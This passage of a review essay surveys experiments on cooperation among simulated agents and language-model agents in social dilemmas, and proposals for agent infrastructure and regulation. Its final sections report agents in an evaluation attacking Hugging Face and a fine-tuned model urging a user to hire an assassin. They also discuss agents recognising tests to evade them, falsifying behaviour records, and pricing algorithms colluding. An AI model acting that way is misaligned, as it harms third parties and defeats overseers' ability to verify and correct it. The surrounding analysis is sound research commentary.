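Wang and colleagues chose which score would count as success, but in Bailey's (2025) *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, survival determined success. His simulated creatures eat plants, reproduce, and die of old age, hunger or attacks by others. This makes his world closer to Waltz's picture of competition than Gathering or Harvest are, since no agent can die in those games.

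Each creature inherits from its mother numbers that determine how rewarding it finds food, offspring and other things. It also inherits an expectation of how much of each kind of reward a creature should have collected by a given age. If a mother has collected more of one kind than expected, she passes on a slightly higher value for it, and if less, a slightly lower one. Mothers whose habits help them reproduce pass on their adjustments more often. Bailey calls the method RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation.

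He tested it by giving the creatures a reward for picking up useless coins. The reward began at 0.3, the same as for a unit of food. With fixed rewards and no further learning, populations coped with up to 30 new coins every ten seconds. At 50 or more, they always died out because they spent too much time collecting coins.

Bailey then increased the supply gradually. When the rewards stayed fixed, all 80 populations died out, including those that kept learning or whose bodies could evolve. When mothers could adjust the rewards, 10 of 12 populations survived a fast increase and 8 of 10 survived a slower one. In the survivors, the reward for a coin had fallen to about 0.03 or 0.04. The creatures still picked up coins nearby but no longer neglected food for them.

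The method had limits. When the creatures' bodies evolved as well, all 12 populations died out under the fast increase, although 9 of 12 survived the slow one. When coins were mildly poisonous, 9 of 12 populations survived, but none of 12 survived when the poison was stronger. When coins provided energy and helped reproduction, the reward for coins rose to the maximum of 1.

These results support one premise of the realist argument, that motives which endanger survival can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. They are weak evidence about kindness, because collecting a useless coin harms the collector and helps nobody, whereas a kind act helps somebody who may return the favour. Bailey's creatures could give things to each other, but he found no consistent trend in these transfers. The creatures also shared one policy, trained on everybody's experience, so each creature's behaviour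 depended only partly on the values it had inherited. A test of the realist argument would need creatures that each act on their own motive and can gain by exploiting a generous neighbour.

### Who decides which agents continue

The realist argument assumes that the actors who compete best are the ones who remain. This need not be true of artificial agents, because a developer decides which agents to copy and can use a criterion other than each agent's own earnings. Wang and colleagues, for example, selected reward networks by the group's total. An agent that loses to selfish neighbours in a game can still be copied many times if its developer values what it does for the group.

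A realist could answer that such a developer is an authority above the agents. The developer does not enforce their agreements, but it decides which agents continue, and no government does this for states. On this view, kindness that survives under these conditions is not evidence against a theory about anarchy. This answer also limits how far the theory applies to artificial agents. The theory would apply most directly if the agents' own earnings decided which of them continued, for instance if agents could pay for more copies of themselves, or if developers under market pressure copied whichever agents earned most.

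Developers who select for kindness would still have to choose the right test. The shared reward networks evolved only in groups where everyone had the same motive, so selection did not favour any defence against exploitation. If some members of each group had a fixed selfish motive, a kind reward network would spread only if it raised the group's total despite them. Agents that refuse to clean for a persistent free rider might then do better than agents that clean for everyone.

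## Restraint among language-model agents

The motives of the agents described so far were numbers that a designer or a process of selection had set in a formula. A language model has no such formula. Its developer trains it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then trains it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, and a user gives it instructions in ordinary language. Its motive is whatever aims this training and these instructions have given it. Researchers can read the instructions, but they have to infer the rest from what the model does, which also depends on the game it is playing.

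Most language-model agents don't learn by playing. They read a description of the rules and of what has happened so far, then choose an action. They don't have to discover by trial and error that an early action causes a late loss, but they still have to foresee it. A model that can't predict the effects of overfishing may empty a lake even if it isn't greedy.

Models' training data also includes discussions of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a familiar answer may reflect that text rather than a model's motive. For this reason, Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, did not tell their models that a repeated game was repeated.

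### Training a model on a moral reward

One experiment specifies the motive explicitly in the reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. They used the same kinds of moral reward that they had previously given to small reinforcement learners, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

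Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating always raises the total by 2, from 4 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 4 against a defector. The deontological reward does not restrict how a model treats a defector.

Moral training also worked on models that had already learned to play selfishly, which unlearned that strategy once the reward changed. This is encouraging for anyone who has to correct a badly trained model, although these models had learned the selfish strategy only recently and in the same game.

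A model that cooperates after such training may have learned to care about the total payoff, or only to give a particular answer to a particular question. Tennant and colleagues therefore tested the trained models on four other games and found that some of the moral strategies carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model learned anything general.

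In the versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt used earlier, cooperating also gives the higher total payoff whatever the partner does. A model that always cooperates would therefore behave the same in both games as one that maximises the total. Distinguishing them would require a game in which cooperating can lower the total.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) pursues the same goal with a different method. It calculates what a selfish player, or a partly moral player of the kind Alger and Weibull described, would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trains OpenAI's GPT-4o to copy those answers. The formula is again explicit, but the model is trained only on the choices that follow from it and never receives the reward itself.

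### Emptying the lake by mistake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses. The instructions avoid suggesting that the agents should be cooperative or greedy.

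Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each takes 11, they ruin the lake in four months. It starts the second month with 90 tons, the third with 70 and the fourth with 30, which is less than the 55 they want.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings: the lake, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. Most models nearly always destroyed the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full year in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent and GPT-4-turbo with 40 per cent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons for failure are still instructive.

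In a separate test, each model had to predict how the resource would change or choose a sustainable catch. Models that answered well kept their resources alive longer. Accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in average survival time between models. This suggests that much of the overfishing came from poor arithmetic or foresight, though the correlation is based on a small number of models, and the stronger ones differ from the weaker ones in many ways.

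The researchers then tried a moral cue called universalisation, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. This resembles the second term in Alger and Weibull's formula. Before each decision, the researchers added a statement to the agents' memory that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Compared with runs without the statement, the resource lasted four months longer on average, the agents' gains rose by 29 units, and efficiency rose by 24 per cent (p < 0.001 for each).

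But the statement also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many of them had been unable to calculate. Knowing the limit may have helped them as much as the statement's moral content did. A fair comparison would give another group the same limit, presented as a fact about fish, without mentioning what everyone does.

Communication also reduced overuse among the four models that had sometimes succeeded, where agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more (p < 0.001). Although nothing the agents said was binding and nobody could enforce a quota, in most conversations they settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. This resembles the effect of non-binding messages in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races, though here the messages may also have helped agents work out the sustainable limit.

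Piatti and colleagues also tested the effect of motive by adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. It joined four GPT-4o agents after they had had three months to establish a norm. The number of runs that lasted the year fell from eight in fifteen to five in fifteen. Equality, on a scale where 100 means equal catches, dropped from 94 to 72. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others discussed it with the group.

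The fall in survival is small for so few runs. The newcomer also differed from the others in more than its motive, because it had not seen the first three months and so didn't know the norm it was breaking. A test with a well-meaning newcomer that was equally unaware of the norm would have shown how much of the damage came from selfishness.

### Thinking longer and giving less

Li and Shirado asked whether reasoning before answering makes a model more or less cooperative. In their public-goods game, four players each decide whether to put their points into a common pool. The pool doubles and the four share it equally, so each point contributed returns half a point to the giver.

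In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent of trials when it had to work through fifteen steps first (p < 0.001). Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by 58 per cent.

They then compared ordinary models with "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single round.

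| Models, ordinary and reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version (Google) | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

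Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in every model family, but the differences between families were just as large, and reasoning did not make all models behave alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model defected almost every time, while Claude cooperated almost every time even after extended thinking.

Reasoning may make models selfish, or it may make them better at finding the choice with the highest payoff for themselves, which in a single round is defection. In one of the GPT-4o trials, the last of the five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". GPT-4o had written these steps itself, and nothing in the payoffs required that one. At least in that trial, the chain of reasoning introduced self-interest as a goal, in addition to working out which choice had the highest payoff.

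In a repeated version, Li and Shirado tested groups of four with every mix of GPT-4o and o1, running each mix 100 times for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o alone finished with 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 alone with 740. As often happens with unconditional generosity, o1 free-rode on GPT-4o in mixed groups and earned more. GPT-4o gradually contributed less and o1 somewhat more, but the decrease was larger than the increase. Even in groups with two of each model, cooperation ended below 50 per cent.

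### A choice of institutions

A group can protect its generous members if it can punish the others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose whether to join a group that allowed punishment. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two institutions and decided how much of its 20 tokens to put into that institution's common pool. The game multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the institution's members. In one institution, members could then spend a token to give another member one token or take away three, while the other institution allowed neither.

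If all seven join the same institution, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 to the giver, so a selfish agent keeps everything. The prompts gave the agents no goal. The researchers ran most models five times, but they ran o1-preview and o3-mini's high-reasoning setting only once because of the expense.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Payoff per round |
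|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five, all reasoning models, contributed less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also say that the ordinary models consistently earned more, but in their figures GPT-4o-mini earned less than three of the five reasoning models.

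People in the original version of this experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. They gave 1.66 punishments for each reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards deter free riders only weakly in this game, because a reward moves a token from one agent to another and a free rider loses only the chance of receiving one. Llama's groups had no free riders, so their results don't show whether rewards alone would keep a group cooperating if a free rider joined.

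The experiment is weaker evidence about institutions than its design suggests, because the agents chose which one to join. Models that contributed a lot mostly joined the institution with sanctions, but the same disposition could have led them to do both. All the agents running o3-mini on its medium setting also joined that institution, yet they contributed only about 11 tokens each. To measure the effect of sanctions, researchers would have to assign groups to an institution at random.

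The models also explained their decisions. The most cooperative groups gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than the groups whose cooperation collapsed. The collapsing groups more often appealed to equilibrium strategy or free-riding. This is consistent with two different motives, but a model's explanation is also part of its output and may not reflect the real cause of its choice.

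### The same payoffs with a moral story

A Prisoner's Dilemma can have the same payoffs whether it is about abstract options or about cheating a business partner. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) uses this to vary the moral stakes separately from the incentives. In one scenario, two companies compete for users and can train their products on data that violates people's privacy. If neither uses the data, they split the market. If only one does, it takes 75 per cent. If both do, watchdogs notice and only 60 new users sign up that month, 30 for each company.

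The other stories concern honest reporting between business partners and using a cleaner but more expensive production process. Backmann and colleagues combined these three stories and a neutral version with two games (the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game), two opponents (one that always cooperates and one that always defects), and the presence or absence of a threat to survival. They ran each of nine models five times in each of the 32 combinations. The agents received no explicit goal.

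Every model cooperated more when there was a moral story, but none was consistently moral. Cooperation rose from 20 to 68 per cent for GPT-4o, from 34 to 56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 1 to 15 for DeepSeek-R1. With a story, GPT-4o-mini cooperated most, at 76 per cent, and Qwen-3-235B least, at 8 per cent, up from 0 without one.

The story did not change the payoffs or the agents' instructions. It most likely cued aims that the models already had from training, so it tested their motives more than it changed them. The results also depend on the setting. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas, but only 20 per cent of the time in the neutral games here. A lower rate is unsurprising, since these games were repeated and half the opponents always defected, but neither figure measures how cooperative GPT-4o is in general.

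In the survival condition, which had no counterpart in Gathering or Harvest, the simulation ended early if an agent's payoff fell below a threshold. All nine models behaved less morally under this threat, as Waltz would have expected. But the agents could usually secure their survival by defecting, so we can't tell from this result whether they valued survival or merely took the threshold as a hint about the game's goal.

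Backmann and colleagues also estimated how much each factor mattered. They fitted a statistical model to predict cooperation, then scrambled one factor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The table gives each factor's share of the total for four language models, with the three stories added together.

| Factor | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
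| Moral story | 21% | 39% | 57% | 42% |
| Type of game | 28% | 31% | 26% | 53% |
| Opponent's behaviour | 37% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Threat to survival | 14% | 8% | 2% | −3% |
| Variation explained (R²) | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Claude responded most to what its opponent did, and GPT-4o responded most to the story. For Llama, only a quarter of the variation was explained, and the shares are portions of that quarter. Lewontin's warning applies to all four columns, because milder stories or a harsher threat would have changed the percentages.

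Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying motives and surroundings together, but a story is a weak substitute for an assigned motive. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) also attempted a combined design. It placed ten agents in a public-goods game and varied the share of "anchor" agents in the group, whether contributions were public, and whether the agents knew when the game would end. It ran 108 games, with three models and three runs per combination. For an ordinary agent, however, the anchors are part of the surroundings, so changing their share does not change that agent's own motive. A more complete design would give the same model a selfish goal in some runs and a prosocial goal in others, under each set of rules.

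### Rules for models told to be selfish

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models under several sets of rules. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and all were told to maximise their own points. They played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game, in every possible pairing or grouping, three times each.

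With no special rules, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with the earlier finding that reasoning models were less cooperative. The comparison is imperfect because the models were told to maximise their own points, so a model that defected was doing as instructed. The results show that the newer models follow a selfish instruction by defecting, but not what they would do without one.

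The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. With reputation, players change partners but see what each new partner did before. With mediation, a player can let a third party choose its move after seeing the third party's plan. With contracts, players can agree to transfer points depending on what each does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

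Mediation, the least familiar of these, lets players delegate their moves to a mediator. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With this study's payoffs of R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, two players who delegate get 2 each. A player who defects instead of delegating gets only 1 against a player who delegates, because the mediator defects too. Nobody can exploit a player who delegates, so even a suspicious and selfish player has reason to delegate.

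Repetition instead restrains agents through the threat of retaliation, as in Baker's repeated game. Here a game lasts five rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns 10, while defecting from the start against a partner who then never cooperates again earns 7.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation among perfectly selfish players, although repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation also requires a fuller record. In practice, payoffs differed greatly between mechanisms. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates. The last column shows the payoff after simulated selection.

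| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with longer chains of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The instructed motive was the same in every row, so the rules caused the differences between them. A structural realist can easily accept the results for contracts and mediators, since the game enforces both. The result for repetition is harder to dismiss, because selfish models captured more than half of the possible gain without an enforcer. However, they could see each other's past moves perfectly and faced no risk of destruction, which Jervis would consider very favourable conditions.

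The poor result for reputation is puzzling. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. More information about past partners also seemed to worsen results, though the margins of error for the two versions overlap. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms, so agents may not cooperate even when a rule makes cooperation rational.

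*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports the opposite kind of insensitivity. Five models played a game based on climate negotiations, in which six players contribute to a fund and risk losing whatever they have kept if it falls short. Suppose each player has 40 points and a fair share is 20. If one player's share decides whether the fund succeeds, contributing leaves that player with 20 points for certain, while withholding the share leaves it with either 40 or nothing. Contributing is worthwhile only if the risk of losing everything is above one half, and at zero risk it loses the player 20 points for no benefit.

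Most of the models nevertheless contributed about the fair share at every level of risk, including zero. When the researchers asked separately which choice was better, several models ranked the choices correctly and changed their ranking as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. These models had not simply misunderstood the payoffs. They may have preferred fairness or habitually chosen the obvious round number. Either way, their contributions did not respond to a change in payoffs that would have changed a selfish player's choice.

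### Selection among language models

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) added selection over several generations. Twelve agents played twelve rounds of a game in which one player in each pair could give up some of its resources and the other received double that amount. The two never met again, so a donor could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Each donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the agent it was paired with in that turn had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

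In each run, all twelve agents used the same model, and every agent had instructions to finish with as many units as possible. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each of the three models had five runs.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o became slightly less generous. The rules, the stated goal and the method of selection were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the models. They could have differed in aims left over from training or in skill at designing strategies. Claude's strategies grew much more elaborate over the generations, with exact percentages and smaller gifts to stingy agents.

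Whether cooperation took hold among Claude agents also depended on how much the first generation gave away. In the three runs where it took hold, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their resources. In the two where it failed, they gave 44 and 47 per cent. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern resembles the Stag Hunt, where selection favours restraint only once enough of the population shows it.

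Vallinder and Hughes then let donors punish recipients by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This made Claude's groups richer and Gemini's much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with 1.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.06 per cent for Claude. Since Claude's agents hardly ever punished, the possibility of punishment may have been enough to make their groups richer.

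All twelve agents shared a model, so a kinder model never had to compete with a more selfish one. The last column of the *CoopEval* table reports the results of such competition. Tewolde and colleagues simulated it by starting with equal numbers of each model and, using the payoffs they had already measured, increasing the share of those that earned more over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection drove out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and the small remaining gains from cooperation shrank further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised cooperation almost to the maximum.

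Selection in these populations favored models that cooperated well when the rules rewarded it, and GPT-4o, the most generous model without rules, did worst under them. Generosity could still be a handicap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too accommodating under contracts and scored only 0.56 when all six models were equally common. Its score rose to 0.80 after selection because the models that had occasionally defected against it had become much rarer.

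## Training motives or designing surroundings for future agents

Companies have begun to let language-model agents buy goods, negotiate and write software for people whose interests differ. Developers can try to make these agents restrain themselves by training them to care about others. Developers and governments can also treat the agents' motives as uncertain and build rules and institutions around the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the first approach to driver training and the second to traffic lights, and considers them complementary.

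### Driver training and traffic lights

A developer can train a motive with a moral reward, as Tennant and colleagues did with a small language model. It can also write down principles and train the model to prefer answers that fit them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes this method, which is called constitutional AI. If the developer publishes the principles, other people can at least read what character it wanted the model to have.

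Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, would like to give agents "cooperative dispositions", and cite inequity aversion and the influence reward as examples that worked in games. Because they doubt that anyone can always adjust an agent's objectives, they also make the more modest suggestion that developers could change the training data or methods to reduce vengefulness and the habit of treating another's gain as one's own loss. Such traits matter even when the user sets the goal, because two agents told to get a good price may react very differently to an insulting offer.

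Chan and colleagues instead propose "agent infrastructure", technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents. Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. Certificates would show which tools an agent can use or how closely a human supervises it. Oversight layers would let somebody stop an action, and rollbacks would undo one. Commitment devices would enforce agreements, as the contracts did in Cleanup and Harvest.

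Hadfield and Koh point out that markets already depend on infrastructure of this kind, which people had to invent. The Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames to help collect taxes, and today a firm must register with a state before it can sue in that state's courts. Agents have no equivalent. Hadfield and Koh discuss registration, new liability rules, records of past behaviour, and licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) adds payment networks and ways for agents to find each other's services. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes a separate, sandboxed economy for agents, with several levels of oversight that work at machine speed.

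Copying institutions from human markets may not be enough. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) argues that these institutions depend on assumptions about the people in them, and that engineered agents have different constraints. For example, banning a dishonest trader works partly because the trader can't become somebody else, but an owner can delete a banned agent and start a fresh copy under a new name.

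In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) cover both individual agents and institutions, but for agents they focus mainly on improving skill. They take agents' fundamental preferences as given and leave the problem of aligning them largely to another field. An agent that understands others well and makes credible promises may still be completely selfish. Dafoe and colleagues also report Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important problem.

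### Agents that somebody else trained

A developer can train only its own models. Hammond and colleagues therefore think that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help if independent, self-interested companies develop the agents and the agents act freely. Making each agent serve its own user faithfully doesn't solve the problem either. In one of their examples, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. If every assistant did this, the restaurants would fill with bookings nobody meant to keep.

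However, there may be only a few developers. Hammond and colleagues expect a few similar models to power many agents, because only well-resourced companies can afford to build the most advanced ones. Suppose one developer's model powers 60 per cent of agents, and agents meet in random pairs. At least one agent will use that model in 84 per cent of encounters, and both will in 36 per cent. In a Stag Hunt, one prosocial player is often enough, so the developer could improve most encounters by giving its model a prosocial motive. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner would exploit a prosocial agent, so only the 36 per cent of encounters in which both agents use the model would be safe.

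Hadfield and Koh note that businesses can also fine-tune commercial models, and that anyone can download and modify an open-weight one. These changes may undo a developer's well-intended training. Concentration also has a drawback, since a flaw in a widely used model will affect many agents at once.

Rules for agents could apply no matter who trained them, just as traffic lights apply to all drivers wherever they learned to drive. But some of the proposed infrastructure depends on wide adoption. Chan and colleagues say that an agent's ID is useful only if others recognise it, while an oversight layer or a rollback helps even the first company to adopt one. They expect online platforms to drive the adoption of identity binding, since customers may prefer a service for which some person is ultimately responsible.

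A rule also has to reach whoever is responsible for the agent. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene.

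*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person. Before an agent took a covered action, the system would check the action against the legal instruments that define the agent's authority. This would help with careless owners. Criminals would have no reason to register unless platforms turned unregistered agents away.

Even when an agent's owner is known, a court must still decide whether the owner should pay for the harm the agent causes. Hadfield and Koh observe that the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who gives an agent an instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" will not foresee much of what it does. Alternatively, the law could make the agent itself a legal person that others can sue, but the agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize.

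Fines work only if the agent or its owner minds losing money, so even this approach assumes something about motives. Several of the language models that played the climate game contributed the same amount whatever the risk of losing everything. An agent so insensitive to its payoffs might also ignore a fine, in which case the fine would have to work through its owner.

### Checking a motive from outside

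Uncertainty about intentions can start a war that neither side wants, so a peaceful motive is much more useful if others can verify it. Hadfield and Koh doubt that even the developer can be sure of an AI agent's motives. They compare a reward to a contract, which can never cover every situation, and conclude about such agents that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, after which it also advised a user who was having trouble with their spouse to hire an assassin. Published principles don't remove this uncertainty, because they describe what the developer wanted, not what training produced.

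Testing can help. Hammond and colleagues suggest traps that make an agent believe nobody is watching and give it a chance to defect. An agent that can recognise these tests could pass them all, and one that can't may still defect too rarely to be caught. If an agent defects at one opportunity in a thousand, a hundred independent tests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once.

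Software has one advantage over governments in that others can inspect it. Clifton adds that if two systems let copies of themselves inspect each other, the copies could report back only the information needed to reach an agreement, so neither system would expose its weaknesses.

Inspection may even make motives irrelevant. Hadfield and Koh discuss Tennenholtz's idea of a program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. Suppose both players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both players get 3. If either player submitted a different program, the other player's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so even selfish players have good reason not to switch.

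That works because the programs are short enough to check. A large language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict its behaviour from them. The other side must also know that the code it inspected is the code now running. Chan and colleagues list a version of this problem as an open question: how to verify that a certificate belongs to the agent one is dealing with.

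One proposal is to limit certificates to claims that somebody can feasibly check, such as which tools an agent has or whether it follows a procedure for deleting confidential data. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever its motive. But the more tools an agent needs for its work, the less protection such limits on access give, and people want agents mainly for what they can do with tools.

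The surroundings can be hard to verify as well. A record of past behaviour encourages cooperation only if it is accurate, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify theirs. They cite a model by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down when long-lived players can manipulate their records, though players with medium-length lives can sometimes sustain it.

### When stubborn agents earn more

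Competition could reward developers for making their agents less restrained. Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game", in which people choose their agents' preferences before the agents bargain with each other. They worry that this game could become a race to the bottom.

Suppose two agents bargain over a deal worth 100 (the numbers are invented). Two accommodating agents split it equally. A stubborn agent accepts nothing below 70. An accommodating agent agrees to this and keeps 30, but two stubborn agents never reach a deal. If a share q of agents are stubborn, a stubborn agent earns 70(1 − q) on average and an accommodating one earns 50(1 − q) + 30q. These are equal when q = 0.4.

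Owners who keep switching to whichever kind earns more will therefore end up with 40 per cent stubborn agents. The share rises no further because stubborn agents do badly against each other. By then, 16 per cent of negotiations fail, and owners of either kind earn 42 on average instead of the 50 they would earn if nobody used stubborn agents.

Training can also produce spite when it selects agents by how well they do relative to their opponents, so Clifton suggests finding and removing the training environments that encourage it. He adds that this should not make the agents less competitive. This condition matters because a developer that loses customers by training a gentler agent has a reason to stop.

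Chan and colleagues hope that certificates could instead start "races to the top". In the example, suppose accommodating agents could recognise stubborn ones and switch to other partners without losing anything. Stubborn agents would then make no deals, and their owners would replace them. This depends on honest certificates, and Chan and colleagues give a discouraging precedent. A company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a lenient certifier.

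A regulator could charge for the behaviour without having to determine the motive. A charge of more than 20 on every demand for 70 would make stubbornness unprofitable even when all the other agents were accommodating, but it would also penalise a seller with high costs who had a good reason to ask for 70. Hadfield and Koh expect that governments may set minimum standards for how developers train and test agents. If a standard applies to every developer in a market and somebody enforces it, no developer gains customers there by ignoring it.

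*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines whom an authority should punish or reward. Its model is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which some cooperators pay to punish defectors and others pay to reward cooperators. Fining defectors was the only institutional punishment that worked consistently. Fining the players who punished or rewarded others, as a government might to discourage vigilantes or bribery, reduced cooperation. Rewarding those players increased cooperation, while subsidising ordinary cooperators had little effect.

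The institution in this model always acts, and no rival can replace it. In practice, rivals can replace a private certifier, and a government may hesitate if developers can move abroad. Competitive pressure therefore threatens both approaches, because it can weaken the enforcer as well as the agent's motive. Laws that cover a whole market can resist this pressure better than one developer's training choices can.

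### Whose welfare counts

More cooperation does not always mean more welfare, even among the players. In the model by Nguyen and colleagues, punishment by other players promoted cooperation most strongly, but rewards increased welfare more. If a player spends 1 to change another's payoff by 3, a reward raises the group's total payoff by 2, while a punishment lowers it by 4. The model measures welfare as the players' total payoff minus what the institution spends, so it excludes anyone outside the game.

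The games with apples have the same limitation. They measure success by what the players earn, which can be badly misleading for real agents. Hammond and colleagues treat conflict and collusion as separate risks. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation that other people don't want, usually because it harms them. A remedy for conflict can make collusion worse.

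Petrol stations in Germany began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude. Margins rose without anyone giving the algorithms a social motive. Some researchers cited by Hadfield and Koh believe that learning algorithms settle on high prices because they explore too few alternatives, and that forcing them to explore more brings prices down.

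Concern for the other seller would make collusion easier. If cooperating in the same Prisoner's Dilemma means charging a high price, the sellers' combined profit rises from 2 to 6 when both cooperate instead of defecting. If their customers lose 5, partly because some people stop buying, the sellers gain 4 but everyone together is 1 worse off. A seller that values its rival's profit at more than a third of its own will always charge the high price. By the standards of Cleanup, the pair does very well, because its total profit is high and split equally. To prevent this by training motives, the developer would have to make the agent care about the customers too.

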